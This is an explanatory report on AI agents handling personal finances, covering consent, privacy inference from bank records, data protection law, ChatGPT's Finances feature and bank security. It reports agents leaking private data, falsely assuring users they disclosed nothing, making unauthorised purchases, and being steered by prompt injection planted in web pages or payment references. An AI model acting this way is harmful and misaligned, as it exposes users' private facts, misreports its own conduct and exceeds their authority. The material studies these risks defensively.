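A tester could check a user's understanding by describing ten possible actions and asking which ones the agent would take without consulting her. If she wrongly expects it to ask about automatic renewal, she has not given informed consent to that. Her answers could also improve the settings. For a typical participant in Shimizu and colleagues' experiment, 30 to 40 answers were enough to predict with 79% accuracy whether they would allow other automatic purchases. But a participant's answers about clothes were poor predictors of their answers about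 hotels, and vice versa. Someone's permission to manage her savings may likewise reveal little about how she wants an agent to buy insurance.

To test how easily a customer can withdraw, a tester could let an agent run for a month, then try to stop it and count the minutes and screens this takes. The test should include whatever the agent has already set up, such as scheduled payments, insurance policies that renew and savings locked away for two years. It should also check whether the customer can manage the account herself afterwards, because if she can't, her right to switch the agent off is of little use.

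Li and colleagues' method offers a way to measure loyalty. The tester gives the agent the same request under two conditions and changes only whether somebody else gains from steering it. If *R*₀ is the share of best choices without steering and *R*₁ the share with it, the loss is

*R*₀ − *R*₁.

In their experiment the loss was 78.6 − 17.3 = 61.3 percentage points. To test an agent's owner instead of a shop, the tester would switch the owner's commission on and off. An agent that always chooses badly would also show a small loss, so *R*₀ has to be high too. The tester would need access to the owner's instructions and would have to repeat the test after every model update. Pensions would be harder to test than laptops, because people with different values can reasonably disagree about which pension is best.

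### When there is no other way to be served

Some people never chose to delegate. Raz imagined a man trapped in a pit with enough food to live on, whose only choices are trivial ones such as whether to eat now or later. The man makes choices all day but does not have an autonomous life. A customer whose insurer deals with her only through a chatbot is in a far milder version of his position. She can rephrase her question as often as she likes, but she can't reach anyone with the power to make an exception.

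The DRCF warns that agents could increase the pressure on people to opt in. If most of a bank's customers freely choose to switch to an agent, the bank may close its telephone line because so few people call, and the customers who didn't switch would lose that option.

An alternative can also be unusable in practice. Bank of America sent Californians with frozen benefit cards to a state department that was overwhelmed. Price can also put an alternative out of reach. If a policy costs £300 through an AI agent and £390 by telephone, a poor customer probably can't afford to buy it by telephone. A tester could ask for the same product through both channels and compare the price, the waiting time and whether the employee who answers can change the outcome.

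Removing the automated service would leave other people with fewer options. Those who work nights or find phone calls difficult may depend on it, and they can keep using it if the bank also keeps staff to answer the phone for everyone else.

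## What happens to privacy when AI systems read financial records?

An AI system that reads a customer's bank records can infer much more than what she can afford, including facts about her health and who she lives with. Bank staff could have done this too, but they had little reason to study an ordinary customer's statement line by line. Software can do it for every customer, and an AI agent can then use this information when dealing with shops, insurers and employers. A customer who agrees to the access may not expect the system to infer these facts or use them elsewhere.

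### What a bank statement reveals

A few invented examples show how payments point to private facts, and how easily software could misread them:

| Payments | What software might infer | What may really have happened |
|---|---|---|
| £180 to a fertility clinic | She is trying to have a child | She paid her sister's bill |
| £20 to a mosque every Friday | He is a Muslim | He hires its hall for a football club |
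| Shared rent stops and a solicitor's bill arrives | A couple has separated | They have bought a house together |
| Coffee near the same station at 7.40 each weekday | Where she will be tomorrow morning | Her son uses her card |

A year of payments usually removes the doubt that a single payment leaves. The records also expose people who never agreed to have their information read, such as the account holder's sister.

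Removing names from the records gives only limited protection. In *Unique in the Shopping Mall* (2015), de Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues examined three months of card records from 1.1 million people, without names or card numbers. Knowing the shop and the day of four purchases was enough to single out 90% of them. So few are needed because each purchase rules out most of the remaining people. If one person in 100 used a particular shop on a particular day, that purchase would narrow 1.1 million people to 11,000. A second, unrelated purchase would narrow them to 110, and a third to about one. The researchers counted unique patterns and did not look up anyone's name. Critics replied that stronger anonymisation would have protected the records better.

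A bank or an AI agent already knows whose records it is reading, so the privacy risk depends on how much it can infer from them. Language models have made inference cheap. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) had models guess personal attributes such as location, income and sex from people's Reddit posts. The models' first guesses were right up to 85% of the time and cost about a hundredth as much as human guesses.

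Some banks now use language models to interpret customers' purchases. *From "Who Is This User?" to "What Does This Purchase Mean?"* (2026) describes a system at one bank that interprets patterns of transactions instead of studying each customer separately, so the cost does not rise with the number of customers. The paper acknowledges that this resembles an attack that infers private facts from the same records. The bank keeps the transactions on its own premises and relies on its existing customer agreements for consent to personalised marketing. The evaluation includes no comparison with simpler software, so it doesn't show that language models infer more accurately than older methods.

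### Three ideas of financial privacy

The oldest idea is bank confidentiality, which protects the relationship between a customer and a bank. In *Tournier v National Provincial and Union Bank of England* (1924), a customer had lost his job after a bank manager told his employer about his debts and suspected gambling. The English Court of Appeal held that banks owe their customers a duty of confidence, with exceptions such as when the law compels disclosure or the customer consents. Aggarwal's *Fintech and the Evolving Regulation of Consumer Financial Privacy* describes how the duty weakened as credit-information markets grew and as governments demanded more data after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

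Data protection law, which developed from the 1970s, shifted the emphasis to individual control, so that privacy means a person can decide how others use her data, whoever holds it. Aggarwal thinks this ideal is becoming unworkable because people cannot control, or even understand, what AI infers about them. Some people may also gain from having less control, for instance if a lender that knows more about them offers a cheaper loan. Others lose when a lender uses the same knowledge to exploit their mistakes.

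The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a third idea, contextual integrity, in 2004. It holds that the norms of the setting in which someone shared information still apply when that information moves elsewhere. Whether a flow is acceptable depends on whose information it is, what kind it is, who sends it, who receives it and on what terms. Changing any of these can make an acceptable flow wrong, even if the information was never secret.

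The three ideas lead to different conclusions about the £180 payment to the fertility clinic. Suppose the woman who made it uses a budgeting agent and has agreed to plainly worded terms that let it share her health spending with lenders in return for a £5 monthly discount. The agent's supplier tells a mortgage lender about the clinic, and the lender concludes that she may soon be on maternity leave and offers her a smaller loan.

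The bank has kept her information confidential, because she authorised the connection. She also had control, since she understood the offer and accepted it. But the flow of information violates contextual integrity. The clinic took her payment to treat her, and the bank processed it to pay the clinic. Neither purpose justifies telling a mortgage lender about the treatment. Her consent also affects other women, because if most customers accept the discount, lenders may begin to treat a refusal as a sign of something to hide.

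A defender of individual control could answer that nobody else should overrule a person's decision about her own data, and this objection is hard to answer within contextual integrity. The norms that contextual integrity relies on are also hard to identify for new services, since there are no settled customs about what a budgeting agent may pass on. Nissenbaum allowed for new information flows that serve a setting's purposes better than the old ones, but someone still has to judge whether they do.

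Even so, contextual integrity suits agents better than the other two ideas because it applies to each disclosure as well as the original access. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an assistant booking a medical appointment, which may need to share the user's medical history with the doctor but should not share her financial records. Permission to read both sets of records doesn't determine which the assistant should pass on.

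### How agents strain data protection law

In January 2026 the ICO published a report on AI agents, which it thought might soon help with household finances. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, the report states that it is not guidance or a formal regulatory expectation, so it is best read as the regulator's early thinking.

UK law requires an organisation to have a clear purpose for using personal data, and to use only the data needed for that purpose. The second rule is called data minimisation. An agent that keeps someone's savings at the best rate needs the balance, the current rate and the size of the next few bills, but not the fact that one bill came from a fertility clinic. If its supplier describes the purpose as "improving your financial life", though, almost everything on the statement becomes relevant. The data protection regulator, the ICO, warns against purposes this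 broad in the *Data protection and privacy risks* chapter of its report. It also says that organisations should not give an agent information just because it might be useful later.

The people the ICO consulted disagreed about how to apply this. Some thought users should share more data gradually, as an agent proves reliable. Others preferred broad access from the start, arguing that agents work better with more context. This is sometimes true, since a savings agent that cannot see a yearly insurance bill might lock away the money needed to pay it.

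An agent can also start using data for new purposes as it works. The ICO expects that future agents may seek out new information, or reuse what they hold, in ways their developers did not anticipate. Lasting memory makes this worse. If an agent wrongly concludes that the account holder was the clinic's patient and remembers that she is "planning a family", the error could affect its advice on pensions, insurance and mortgages for years. She might notice that the advice is odd but never find out why.

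UK law gives extra protection to "special category" data, which includes information about health and religion. An AI agent can infer a person's health or religion even when its task is unrelated to either. The ICO says organisations should assess whether their agents might do this, and either find a valid legal basis or use technical measures to restrict such inferences. Explicit consent is a doubtful basis when people cannot use the service without giving it.

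One request can involve the bank, the firm that connects the account, the agent's supplier, the provider of the underlying model, and a shop. If the customer withdraws her consent, each of these companies may still hold a copy of her records or information inferred from them. A general-purpose assistant also brings together information that different services used to hold separately. The ICO attributes some of this risk to business models and design choices rather than to the technology itself.

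### What ChatGPT can see

These issues already arise in ChatGPT's Finances feature. OpenAI introduced it in May 2026 as a preview for US subscribers to its Pro plan (OpenAI, *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT*, 2026) and extended it to the Plus plan in June. Users of the Free and Go plans can now use it too, according to OpenAI's current help page, *Finances in ChatGPT*. The feature is still limited to the United States, although UK customers of the credit bureau Experian can see their credit scores through Experian's own app inside ChatGPT (PYMNTS, *Experian Lets UK Consumers Check Credit Through ChatGPT*, 2026).

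A user can connect bank and investment accounts to ChatGPT through Plaid, a company that links apps to financial institutions. ChatGPT can then read balances, transactions, investments and debts, but not full account numbers. The user can separately connect an Experian credit report, which adds payment history, credit limits and recent credit checks. ChatGPT also saves "financial memories", which are facts the user mentions that no account would show, such as a loan from a parent. Since May, OpenAI has added the credit report connection and Tax Checkup, a tool that estimates the user's tax for the year.

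ChatGPT's Finances feature cannot move money, pay bills, trade, open or close accounts, or file taxes. The user remains an operator or a collaborator under the five roles described earlier. Other companies' apps inside ChatGPT can support transactions such as trades, and they use their own connections and confirmations.

ChatGPT conversations about connected financial accounts follow the user's general model-training setting. Someone who agreed to training when she used ChatGPT for recipes has therefore also agreed to it for conversations about her debts, unless she changes the setting. Temporary chats don't create memories, but they can't read the connected accounts.

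Disconnecting the accounts removes some of the information and leaves the rest:

| Information | What happens after the user disconnects |
|---|---|
| Synced bank and investment data | OpenAI deletes it within 30 days, and Plaid deletes the data tied to the ChatGPT connection |
| Experian credit report | OpenAI deletes it within 30 days of the user ending that connection |
| Past conversations | They stay until the user deletes them |
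| Financial memories | The user has to delete them separately |
| Tax documents | The user has to delete them separately, and the tax estimate remains even then |

If a patient who has connected her bank account to ChatGPT asks why she spent so much in March, the answer may name the clinic she paid. If she disconnects the account the next day, the transaction will disappear from the synced data within a month, but the answer will still be in her chat history.

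Tax documents get some extra protection. Tax Checkup extracts the information from an uploaded document and tries to remove Social Security numbers before the model receives it. This protection doesn't cover documents the user uploaded in another conversation or documents ChatGPT finds in the user's email.

The move to the Free and Go plans matters because those plans carry advertising. When the feature launched, the trade publication PPC Land (2026) noted that OpenAI's announcement did not say whether account data could influence which advertisements people saw. This had little practical effect at the time, because only Pro subscribers could connect accounts and they saw no advertisements. *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that ChatGPT chooses advertisements by the topic of the current conversation, not from past chats or memories.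 None of this shows that OpenAI uses bank records to select advertisements. But a question about credit card debt reveals something about a user's finances whether or not she has connected an account. OpenAI could address the concern by stating that conversations in Finances never influence advertising.

### Do agents pass on what they should keep private?

An AI agent can read many records without harming privacy if it tells each recipient only what that recipient should know. In recent tests, agents often shared more than that.

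*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen et al., 2026) tested 12 agents on 936 office and personal tasks in copies of applications such as Gmail, Slack and PayPal. In one task, a human resources employee asked the agent to write the hiring manager an update on a job candidate. The agent, running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, came across the candidate's background check while gathering material and included sensitive details from it.

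On their first attempt, the agents disclosed at least one protected fact in 32.5% (Claude Opus 5) to 94.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of tasks. Each agent completed at least 93.8% of tasks. Repeating each task five times raised the share with at least one leak by 4 to 19 percentage points, which matters for an agent that does the same job every week. The software around the model also affected the results. Claude Opus 5 leaked in 43.6% of tasks when it ran in a different agent program.

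These rates don't represent everyday use, because Guo and colleagues kept only tasks that had already made another agent leak and worded the instructions to encourage oversharing, for example by asking for a briefing that needed no other documents. The differences between kinds of information are more useful. On average, the agents leaked 17.1% of credit card details and 29.4% of Social Security numbers, but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. They seem to recognise information that looks secret but miss information that is private only because of who is asking. They could protect or leak a payment to a clinic, since it reveals medical information but looks like an ordinary purchase.

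*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) found a similar spread in an earlier test of 15 agents, which leaked in 67.9% of scenarios on average. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 13.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 98.3%, although both completed most of their tasks. Goel and Gurevych also searched for difficult cases and warn against treating the percentages as real-world risks. In one run, a user asked the agent to send a colleague the remaining items on a to-do list, and it sent all 12, including a vet's appointment and a plumber's visit.

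Longer conversations give an agent more chances to reveal private information. In *Loose Lips*, Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents talk to each other, each with its own user's private details. Leakage rose up to threefold between one turn and six. On average, agents disclosed from under 1% to about 5% of the facts unsuitable for sharing, depending on the model. These rates look lower than those in the other tests, but they measure the share of such facts disclosed, not the share of tasks with any leak, and each user profile held about 147 facts. The models were small ones that anyone can download.

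Bank employees who use agents could cause similar leaks. *CI-Work* (2026) tested agents on workplace tasks and found that models broke the disclosure rules in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases, more often when information went to a manager than to a subordinate.

There is less evidence from ordinary use. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) examined agents that people had deployed on a public platform. It found that 34.6% of them revealed sensitive information about their owners, sometimes about health or money, that was not in the agents' public settings. This figure may not apply to finance, because people who put an agent on a public platform may be less careful than people who connect one to a bank.

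An agent can also reveal information through its actions. In *SPILLage*, Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) ran 180 tasks on live shopping sites. They point out that a site can learn about a user from an agent's clicks, scrolling and route through the pages, even if the agent types nothing private. If a shopping agent has seen the clinic payment and filters vitamins by "pregnancy", it discloses the pregnancy just as it would by writing it in a message.

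After a leak, the agent may falsely reassure the user. *AgentTell* (2026) studied this kind of leak in agents that use a web browser and found that 34.5% of the 4,663 sessions with a leak ended with a message that the agent had disclosed no personal details. But when a form in the same experiments let agents either name the user's health provider or type in details by hand, they typed in the details 88.1% of the time, which kept the provider's name private and still completed the task.

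### Asking only when something looks sensitive

If agents misjudge what to share, users could check each message before the agent sends it. In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how much checking people want and whether it works. They recruited 450 people in the United States and had an agent speak for each one in a simulated group chat with colleagues or relatives. Before the chat, they asked each participant for real personal details, including some the participant wouldn't want the others in the chat to know.

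The researchers varied how much the agent could read: everything the participant had supplied, everything except what they had marked as private, or nothing. They also varied whether the agent asked before sending each message, only when a second model detected something sensitive, or never.

Participants worried most, and trusted the agent least, when it could read everything. They were about as willing to use an agent that could read everything except the private items as one that could read nothing. This suggests that a supplier can gain much of the trust that privacy brings without giving up personalisation.

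People whose agent asked only about sensitive messages were less worried and more trusting than those whose agent asked about every message. They also felt more in control, although they had fewer chances to intervene. In this group, 68% correctly recognised whether the agent had leaked something, compared with 62% of those who approved every message and 58% of those who only watched. With about 150 people in each group, these differences could be due to chance, but they fit the evidence that people stop reading requests when they get too many.

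The detector raised only three false alarms in 2,250 messages, but it missed 61 messages with sensitive content, about one in six of those it should have caught. A participant could therefore feel in control while the agent sent some of their secrets without asking. The chat was not about money, and participants knew that the other people in it were not real, so the experiment is weak evidence of how someone would react to an agent that revealed their debts to their family.

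### Narrower access, shorter storage and local processing

The simplest way to stop an agent from disclosing a fact is to keep the fact from it. For example, a bank could tell a savings agent how much money a customer can spare until March without sending it a list of her payments. She would get nearly all the benefit, and the agent would not learn that she had paid a clinic.

Restricting an agent's data works less well for open-ended tasks. For example, an agent that helps someone cut her spending has to see what she buys. *GapLeak* (2026) also argues that restriction can backfire, because the gap between what an agent knows and what its task requires is the main cause of unauthorised disclosure. A savings agent with too little information should therefore ask the customer instead of trying to fill the gap itself.

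When an agent does need broad access, better instructions help. Goel and Gurevych told three models to identify the recipient, and what was appropriate for that person to know, before writing anything. Leaks fell from 51.7% to 16.2% of attempted tasks, and the share of tasks completed rose from 63.2% to 86.3%. A separate model that censored finished drafts also reduced leaks, but it removed so much necessary information that only 22.5% of tasks succeeded.

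A leak in one task out of six is still far too many for bank records, even in a test designed to be hard. An instruction also works only if the model follows it. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) describes a stricter approach. Software outside the model tracks individual items of private data and blocks the agent from sending them to another service unless the user has authorised it. The user, rather than the model, decides what can be shared, so the protection depends on the user setting sensible permissions.

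Many people won't set privacy controls. In a survey for the ICO, two in five UK adults said they never read cookie policies or settings. The ICO's *Innovation opportunities* suggests that agents could do some of this work by reading privacy policies and comparing them with the user's preferences. Such an agent would need to know what the user wants to keep private, but it wouldn't need the user's bank records. The ICO also proposes layered protections, with strong defaults from the supplier, further limits from the organisation that uses the agent, and detailed choices for the individual.

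Deleting records sooner shortens the time in which a mistake or theft can expose them. If a company's stored data has a 2% chance of leaking each year, a record kept for five years has about a 10% chance of leaking, while one kept for 30 days has less than a 0.2% chance. But OpenAI's promised 30-day limit starts only when the user disconnects, so someone who leaves her accounts connected for five years gets no protection from it during that time. Deletion also can't take back what an agent has already told someone else, and a company that deletes a payment record may keep what it inferred from it. A retention rule for agents should therefore cover memories and inferences, and should apply while the account is still connected.

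Processing financial records on the user's own device would keep them from the agent's supplier. The ICO imagines an agent that compares several contract offers and picks one without giving the providers any personal information. Zhang and colleagues tested other models as leak detectors, and DeepSeek V4 Flash, a smaller open model, caught 95.8% of the sensitive messages but raised more false alarms than the original detector. They suggest that such a detector might also run on the user's own machine.

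Local processing doesn't limit what the software may do with its conclusions, however. The bank that infers customers' attributes from their purchases also keeps the transactions on its own premises, yet it uses the results for marketing. A local agent also has to share some information, because lenders need evidence of income and the agent must contact other companies to find offers. If an agent on the woman's phone searches the web for life insurance that covers fertility treatment, the search company can learn about the treatment even though her bank records never left the phone.

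## How secure is a bank account that an AI agent can enter?

In October 2026, several of the largest US banks said they would not let outside AI agents log in to customers' accounts. Days later, the news site Axios reported that banks had already found such agents in customers' accounts (Madison Mills, *Unvetted AI agents are accessing U.S. bank accounts*, 2026). The customer had generally supplied the password. An agent that logs in this way can do nearly everything the customer can, so the safety of the customer's money depends on the agent's judgement and its supplier's security. A connection authorised by the bank is safer, but the largest US banks let agents use one only to read an account.

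### What the banks confirmed

Banks began blocking outside agents before the Axios report of 22 October. Meta had launched its Muse agent in September, and on 13 October JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors that letting in any outside agent was too risky. "You don't want rogue agents," he said (Hong, 2026, *You don’t want rogue agents*). Bank of America described its own limits on television the next day. Citigroup has said that outside agents may not log in to customers' accounts or make transactions there (Albu, 2026, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*).

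These statements describe the banks' policies, but the banks have said much less about what they have found. A JPMorgan spokesperson told Hong that when the bank detects an agent trying to log in with a customer's credentials, "we do not allow it". That suggests the bank has seen attempts, but it doesn't indicate how many.

The more alarming claims come from Madison Mills's unnamed sources, who said that some agents had contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. Reuters could not immediately verify the detections, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Unnamed sources also said that Morgan Stanley had begun blocking agents, while the bank told Axios that it had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". Both statements could be true, since an agent that a customer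 let in may not count as rogue.

Banks also have difficulty verifying the claim that agents exceeded their instructions. Many can't tell whether a customer directed an agent's activity, according to the same Axios report. If an agent tries to transfer £10,000 at three in the morning, the bank can see that the transfer is unusual, but it has to ask the customer whether she wanted it. The report gives no number of affected accounts and mentions no customer who lost money.

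A much more plausible explanation is that customers are handing over their passwords, which doesn't depend on the software doing anything wrong. The reporter said in CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026) that this explained "a lot of cases". Most banks' rules forbid customers from sharing their passwords, even willingly.

The Axios report doesn't name the companies whose agents the banks had found or include a reply from a supplier. Meta declined to tell Hong whether Muse could still help with finances if more banks shut agents out. It pointed instead to Poppy, a standard it is developing with the customer-service company Sierra. Poppy would let a personal agent identify itself to a business and show that it has the customer's permission. Muse is advertised as connecting to bank accounts through Plaid, which doesn't involve giving Meta the password.

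### A shared password and an authorised connection

With credential sharing, a customer who wants an agent to look after her savings types her bank username and password into the agent's app. The agent uses them to log in to the bank's website, and asks her for the code if the bank texts her one. It can then read the same pages and press the same buttons as she can. Budgeting apps have long used customers' passwords to copy balances from the screen, a practice known as screen scraping.

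With an authorised connection, the app sends the user to the bank's own login page, where she signs in and chooses which accounts to share. The bank then issues an access token, a string of characters that works only for what she approved. The agent's supplier, or a go-between such as Plaid, sends the token with every request, and the bank checks it before answering.

| | Shared password | Authorised connection |
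|---|---|---|
| What the supplier holds | Her username and password | A token limited to what she approved |
| What the bank sees | A login that may look like hers | A request from a known company |
| What the agent can do | Nearly anything she can do online | At the largest US banks, only read data |
| What limits the agent | Her instructions, if it follows them | The permission, which the bank enforces |
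| How she ends access | She changes her password | She withdraws the permission |

An AI agent that uses a customer's phone, internet address and login looks to the bank like the customer, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. The bank therefore can't set a lower limit for her agent than for her. When looking for fraud, it may also struggle to distinguish her agent from a thief's software using the same password. A consultant quoted in the article says some banks check identity only at login, so they may not notice if somebody else takes over later.

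Changing a password to end one company's access also cuts off every other service that relied on the password, and it may not end a session that is already open. Withdrawing a permission affects only that company and leaves the customer's own login unchanged.

An authorised connection doesn't make an agent trustworthy. Its supplier may still lawfully use more of the user's data than the task needs. Even an agent that can only read the account can recommend a fraudulent savings product, and the user may then send the money herself.

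Banks can limit what an AI agent does in a customer's account. In August 2026 the German bank Scalable Capital let customers place trades through ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Hong reports that customers had to approve each trade and that the assistants could not make payments or withdraw money. These limits kept an assistant from sending a customer's savings to a thief, though it could still propose a bad investment.

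### Three ways to lose the money

Bankers use the term "rogue agent" for several problems. Dimon's warning followed incidents in which AI agents got into websites without permission, including a government health data portal. A savings agent is more likely to fail in other ways.

An agent may misunderstand what its owner wants. Suppose it locks her £10,000 away for a year at an excellent rate, although she needs £3,000 of it for a tax bill in January. Every security check would pass, since nobody has attacked the agent. Meta's own employees have complained that Muse took actions they hadn't requested and gave them made-up information, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Staffers Say Muse AI Agent Made Unauthorized Booking* (2026). Their complaints don't show how often this happens, but in the shopping experiment described earlier, every model made many purchases that the person had not authorised.

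An outsider may also mislead the agent through prompt injection, which means planting text that the agent reads and mistakes for instructions. This works because a language model receives its owner's request and the contents of a web page as one stream of words, with no fully reliable way to tell which words to obey. A savings agent can't avoid strangers' text, because it has to read other companies' websites to compare rates. Even a bank statement contains some, since whoever sends a payment can usually write the reference.

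The success rate of attacks on AI agents varies greatly between models. In 2025, Microsoft researchers built a simulated market of restaurants and contractors in which some businesses tried to manipulate customers' agents. Under the strongest prompt injections, GPT-4o sent all its payments to the malicious businesses, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack.

Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* (November 2025) reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded about 1% of the time when the model was using a browser with the company's latest safeguards. The model did worse on a test by the security company Gray Swan, the results of which Anthropic included in the model's system card. A single attempt succeeded about 5% of the time, but attackers succeeded in about a third of cases with ten attempts and in 63% with 100. If every attempt had had the same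 independent chance, an attacker with 100 attempts would almost always have succeeded, so the lower figure suggests that the model resisted some attacks consistently.

These results are a year old, and newer models may do better. But a low rate can still produce many victims, because many agents can read the same misleading page. If a page fools one agent in 1,000 and 200,000 agents read it, 200 customers are at risk. In December 2025, OpenAI said it did not expect anyone to solve prompt injection completely, and compared it to online scams.

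The third danger is a breach at the agent's supplier. Even if the agent works correctly, thieves may use the passwords or tokens that the supplier stored. In August 2025, thieves stole access tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chat product, and used them to copy data from hundreds of companies' customer databases, according to Google's Threat Intelligence Group. Authorised connections can therefore also be breached on a large scale. However, a thief with a stolen read-only token can see a customer's records but can't pay from her account, and the bank can cancel all of a supplier's tokens at once. Stolen passwords, by contrast, may open other accounts if customers have reused them.

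Nobody seems to have published a breach rate for agent suppliers, so customers can't compare this risk with the other two. They can reduce it by giving suppliers less that thieves could steal.

### Tokens, caps and signatures

Payment companies and AI developers now offer several protections for agents that spend money. None of them prevents all three failures, although a spending cap can limit the loss from each:

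| Protection | Agent misreads its owner | Outsider misleads the agent | Supplier is breached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-use payment token | Little help | Limits the loss to one payment | Makes used tokens worthless to thieves |
| Spending cap | Limits the loss | Limits the loss | Limits the loss if the bank enforces the cap |
| Signed record | Helps if she checks the purchase before signing | Exposes payments outside the signed terms | Exposes forged orders if the signing key is safe |
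| Agent identification | No help | Little help | Lets banks shut out that supplier's agents |

A single-use payment token replaces the card number for one purchase, so a thief who copies it afterwards can't use it. The card network or payment company can also limit it to a particular shop, a maximum amount and an expiry time. The payments company Stripe introduced tokens with such limits in September 2025 for purchases inside ChatGPT.

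Stored card numbers are a weakness. In September 2026, a group of global banks warned that shopping agents could expose card details (Revell, 2026, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*). The same month, according to Hong, the Cloud Security Alliance described a campaign in which criminals allegedly used three open-source AI agents to breach at least 27 organisations and take more than 600,000 card records from two of them. Single-use tokens that had already been used would have been useless to the criminals. But if an agent chooses a fraudster's shop, a token won't stop the payment from reaching the fraudster.

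Spending caps are the simplest protection, and they can limit the loss whatever the cause. Their value depends on who enforces them. If a customer only tells her agent to spend no more than £200 a month, a successful prompt injection may cause it to exceed that limit. A bank or card network can refuse payments over the limit whatever the agent does. Robinhood's separate accounts for agents have a similar effect.

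A cap on how much an agent can transfer works better for shopping than for saving. An agent that moves £10,000 between savings accounts needs a limit of at least £10,000, which would also let a thief take that much. For savings, it is more useful to restrict where the money can go, such as by allowing transfers only between the customer's own accounts. This would stop a fraudster from receiving the money, but the agent could still lock up money the customer needs for tax.

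Signed records can show what the customer authorised. The Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced in September 2025, creates these records with digital signatures. The customer's phone uses a secret key to produce a signature that matches only the exact text she approved. If somebody later changes the price or the recipient, the signature no longer matches, and a shop or bank can detect this without knowing the secret key.

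When the customer is present, the agent prepares a basket, and she approves it by signing a record of its contents and price. When she is away, her role is to observe, and the agent relies on a record she signed earlier, which sets out what it may buy and on what conditions.

In the earlier example, an agent bought a woman travel insurance for £54. The conditions she signed might have been "travel insurance for Spain, under £60". The purchase meets them, so the record would be genuine and would support the insurer if she complained that the policy didn't cover cancellation. If she had signed the final basket instead, she might have noticed the gap, provided that the basket displayed it and she read it. A signature proves that she approved the words, but not that she understood them or that they expressed everything she wanted.

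An outsider can also use prompt injection without breaking the signed conditions, for example by steering the agent to a worthless £59 policy. Narrower conditions reduce this risk, but they also give the agent fewer chances to find a good deal.

Agent identification addresses banks' complaint that they can't tell an agent from a person. Poppy is meant to cover how an agent identifies itself, gets permission and works with a company on tasks from buying a sweater to applying for a mortgage. A bank could then set lower limits for agents, record their actions separately, and block one supplier after a breach without locking out its customers. But an agent that misreads its owner's instructions or follows a prompt injection would still have valid identification. Someone using an agent dishonestly has no reason to identify it, so banks would still need to detect software that pretends to be a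 customer.

These protections work best together. A bank might let an identified agent move savings only between the customer's own accounts, and require her signature before it pays anyone new or locks money away. That would prevent the most expensive mistakes, and she would have to check very few actions. The bank would also have to offer a connection that lets the agent do more than read account data, which the largest US banks have so far declined to do.

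### Protecting customers or protecting deposits

The banks' explanation for the blocks is reasonable for passwords. A bank that gives an unidentified agent full access can't control what the agent does, and the customer may not be able to trace the money afterwards. According to Albu, Bank of America says a person should approve money leaving an account, and that it will keep its restrictions while it develops rules on who is liable for payments an AI authorises. Wells Fargo has settled part of that question in its own favour by treating an agent's actions as the customer's from 24 November, according to the fintech newsletter article *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* (Beliūnas, 2026).

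The banks also stand to lose a lot of money if agents move customers' deposits. The average US checking account pays 0.1% interest, while an agent could move idle cash into accounts paying between 3.3% and 5%. On $10,000, the customer would earn at least $330 a year instead of $10. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Albu reports an estimate by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo that paying 3% on these deposits would cost $47 billion a year, close to half the three banks' combined annual earnings. US lenders have told regulators that agents could move idle deposits into higher-yielding products.

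Agents could also come between a bank and its customers. A consultant warns in American Banker's *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?* that people may begin to open an AI app instead of their bank's app. The bank would then have fewer chances to sell them a mortgage or a credit card. JPMorgan is building its own tools and says it won't let outside agents operate in its systems until they are ready.

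Regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions, but their approval doesn't show which motive matters more. Cheap deposits help banks fund loans, so a regulator might welcome the restrictions because they keep the banking system stable, even if some customers earn less.

Banks restricted data sharing before agents became popular. EMARKETER's *Schwab, Fidelity, JPMorgan continue the data access crackdown* describes how Schwab and Fidelity stopped other companies from logging in with customers' passwords, and how JPMorgan introduced fees for access to customer data. EMARKETER accepts that screen scraping is risky, but argues that security justifies shutting companies out only when a bank lacks the resources to build them another way in. The largest US banks have those resources. They do allow authorised connections for reading data, which supports their claim to be acting for security,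 since a bank that cared only about keeping deposits would prefer rivals not to see balances at all.

British experience suggests that banks can safely let authorised services move a customer's money within limits. Since 2022 the UK's competition authority has required the nine largest banks to support recurring payments between a customer's own accounts through authorised connections. The customer agrees once to a limit on each payment and on the total for each period, and the bank enforces both. The arrangement covers only the transfer, so an agent would still need another way to choose and open a new account.

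US law gives customers only uncertain help. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform law, requires financial institutions to give customers certain account information on request, subject to rules from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). Because the section covers access to information, it doesn't clearly entitle customers to have an agent make payments. The CFPB completed its rules in October 2024, and banks were originally due to start complying in April 2026. But the Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data* explains that the rules were challenged in a lawsuit and that the bureau's new leadership began reconsidering them.

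One of the main disputes is whether banks can charge for access to customers' data. The 2024 rules would have barred them from charging customers or the companies customers authorise, but that ban was on hold during the lawsuit and some banks had reportedly begun to charge, according to Morrison Foerster's *On Reconsideration*. In August 2026 the CFPB sent a new proposal to the White House for review without publishing its contents. The bureau had been considering letting banks charge after a set number of free requests, according to a law firm's analysis cited in PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center*.

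A fee like that would fall heavily on companies that supply agents. A budgeting app that reads a balance once a day makes about 30 requests a month, while a savings agent that checks every hour makes about 720. If the first 100 were free, the app's supplier would pay nothing and the agent's supplier would pay for 620. The agent's supplier might pass on the cost, check less often, or encourage customers to share their passwords instead.

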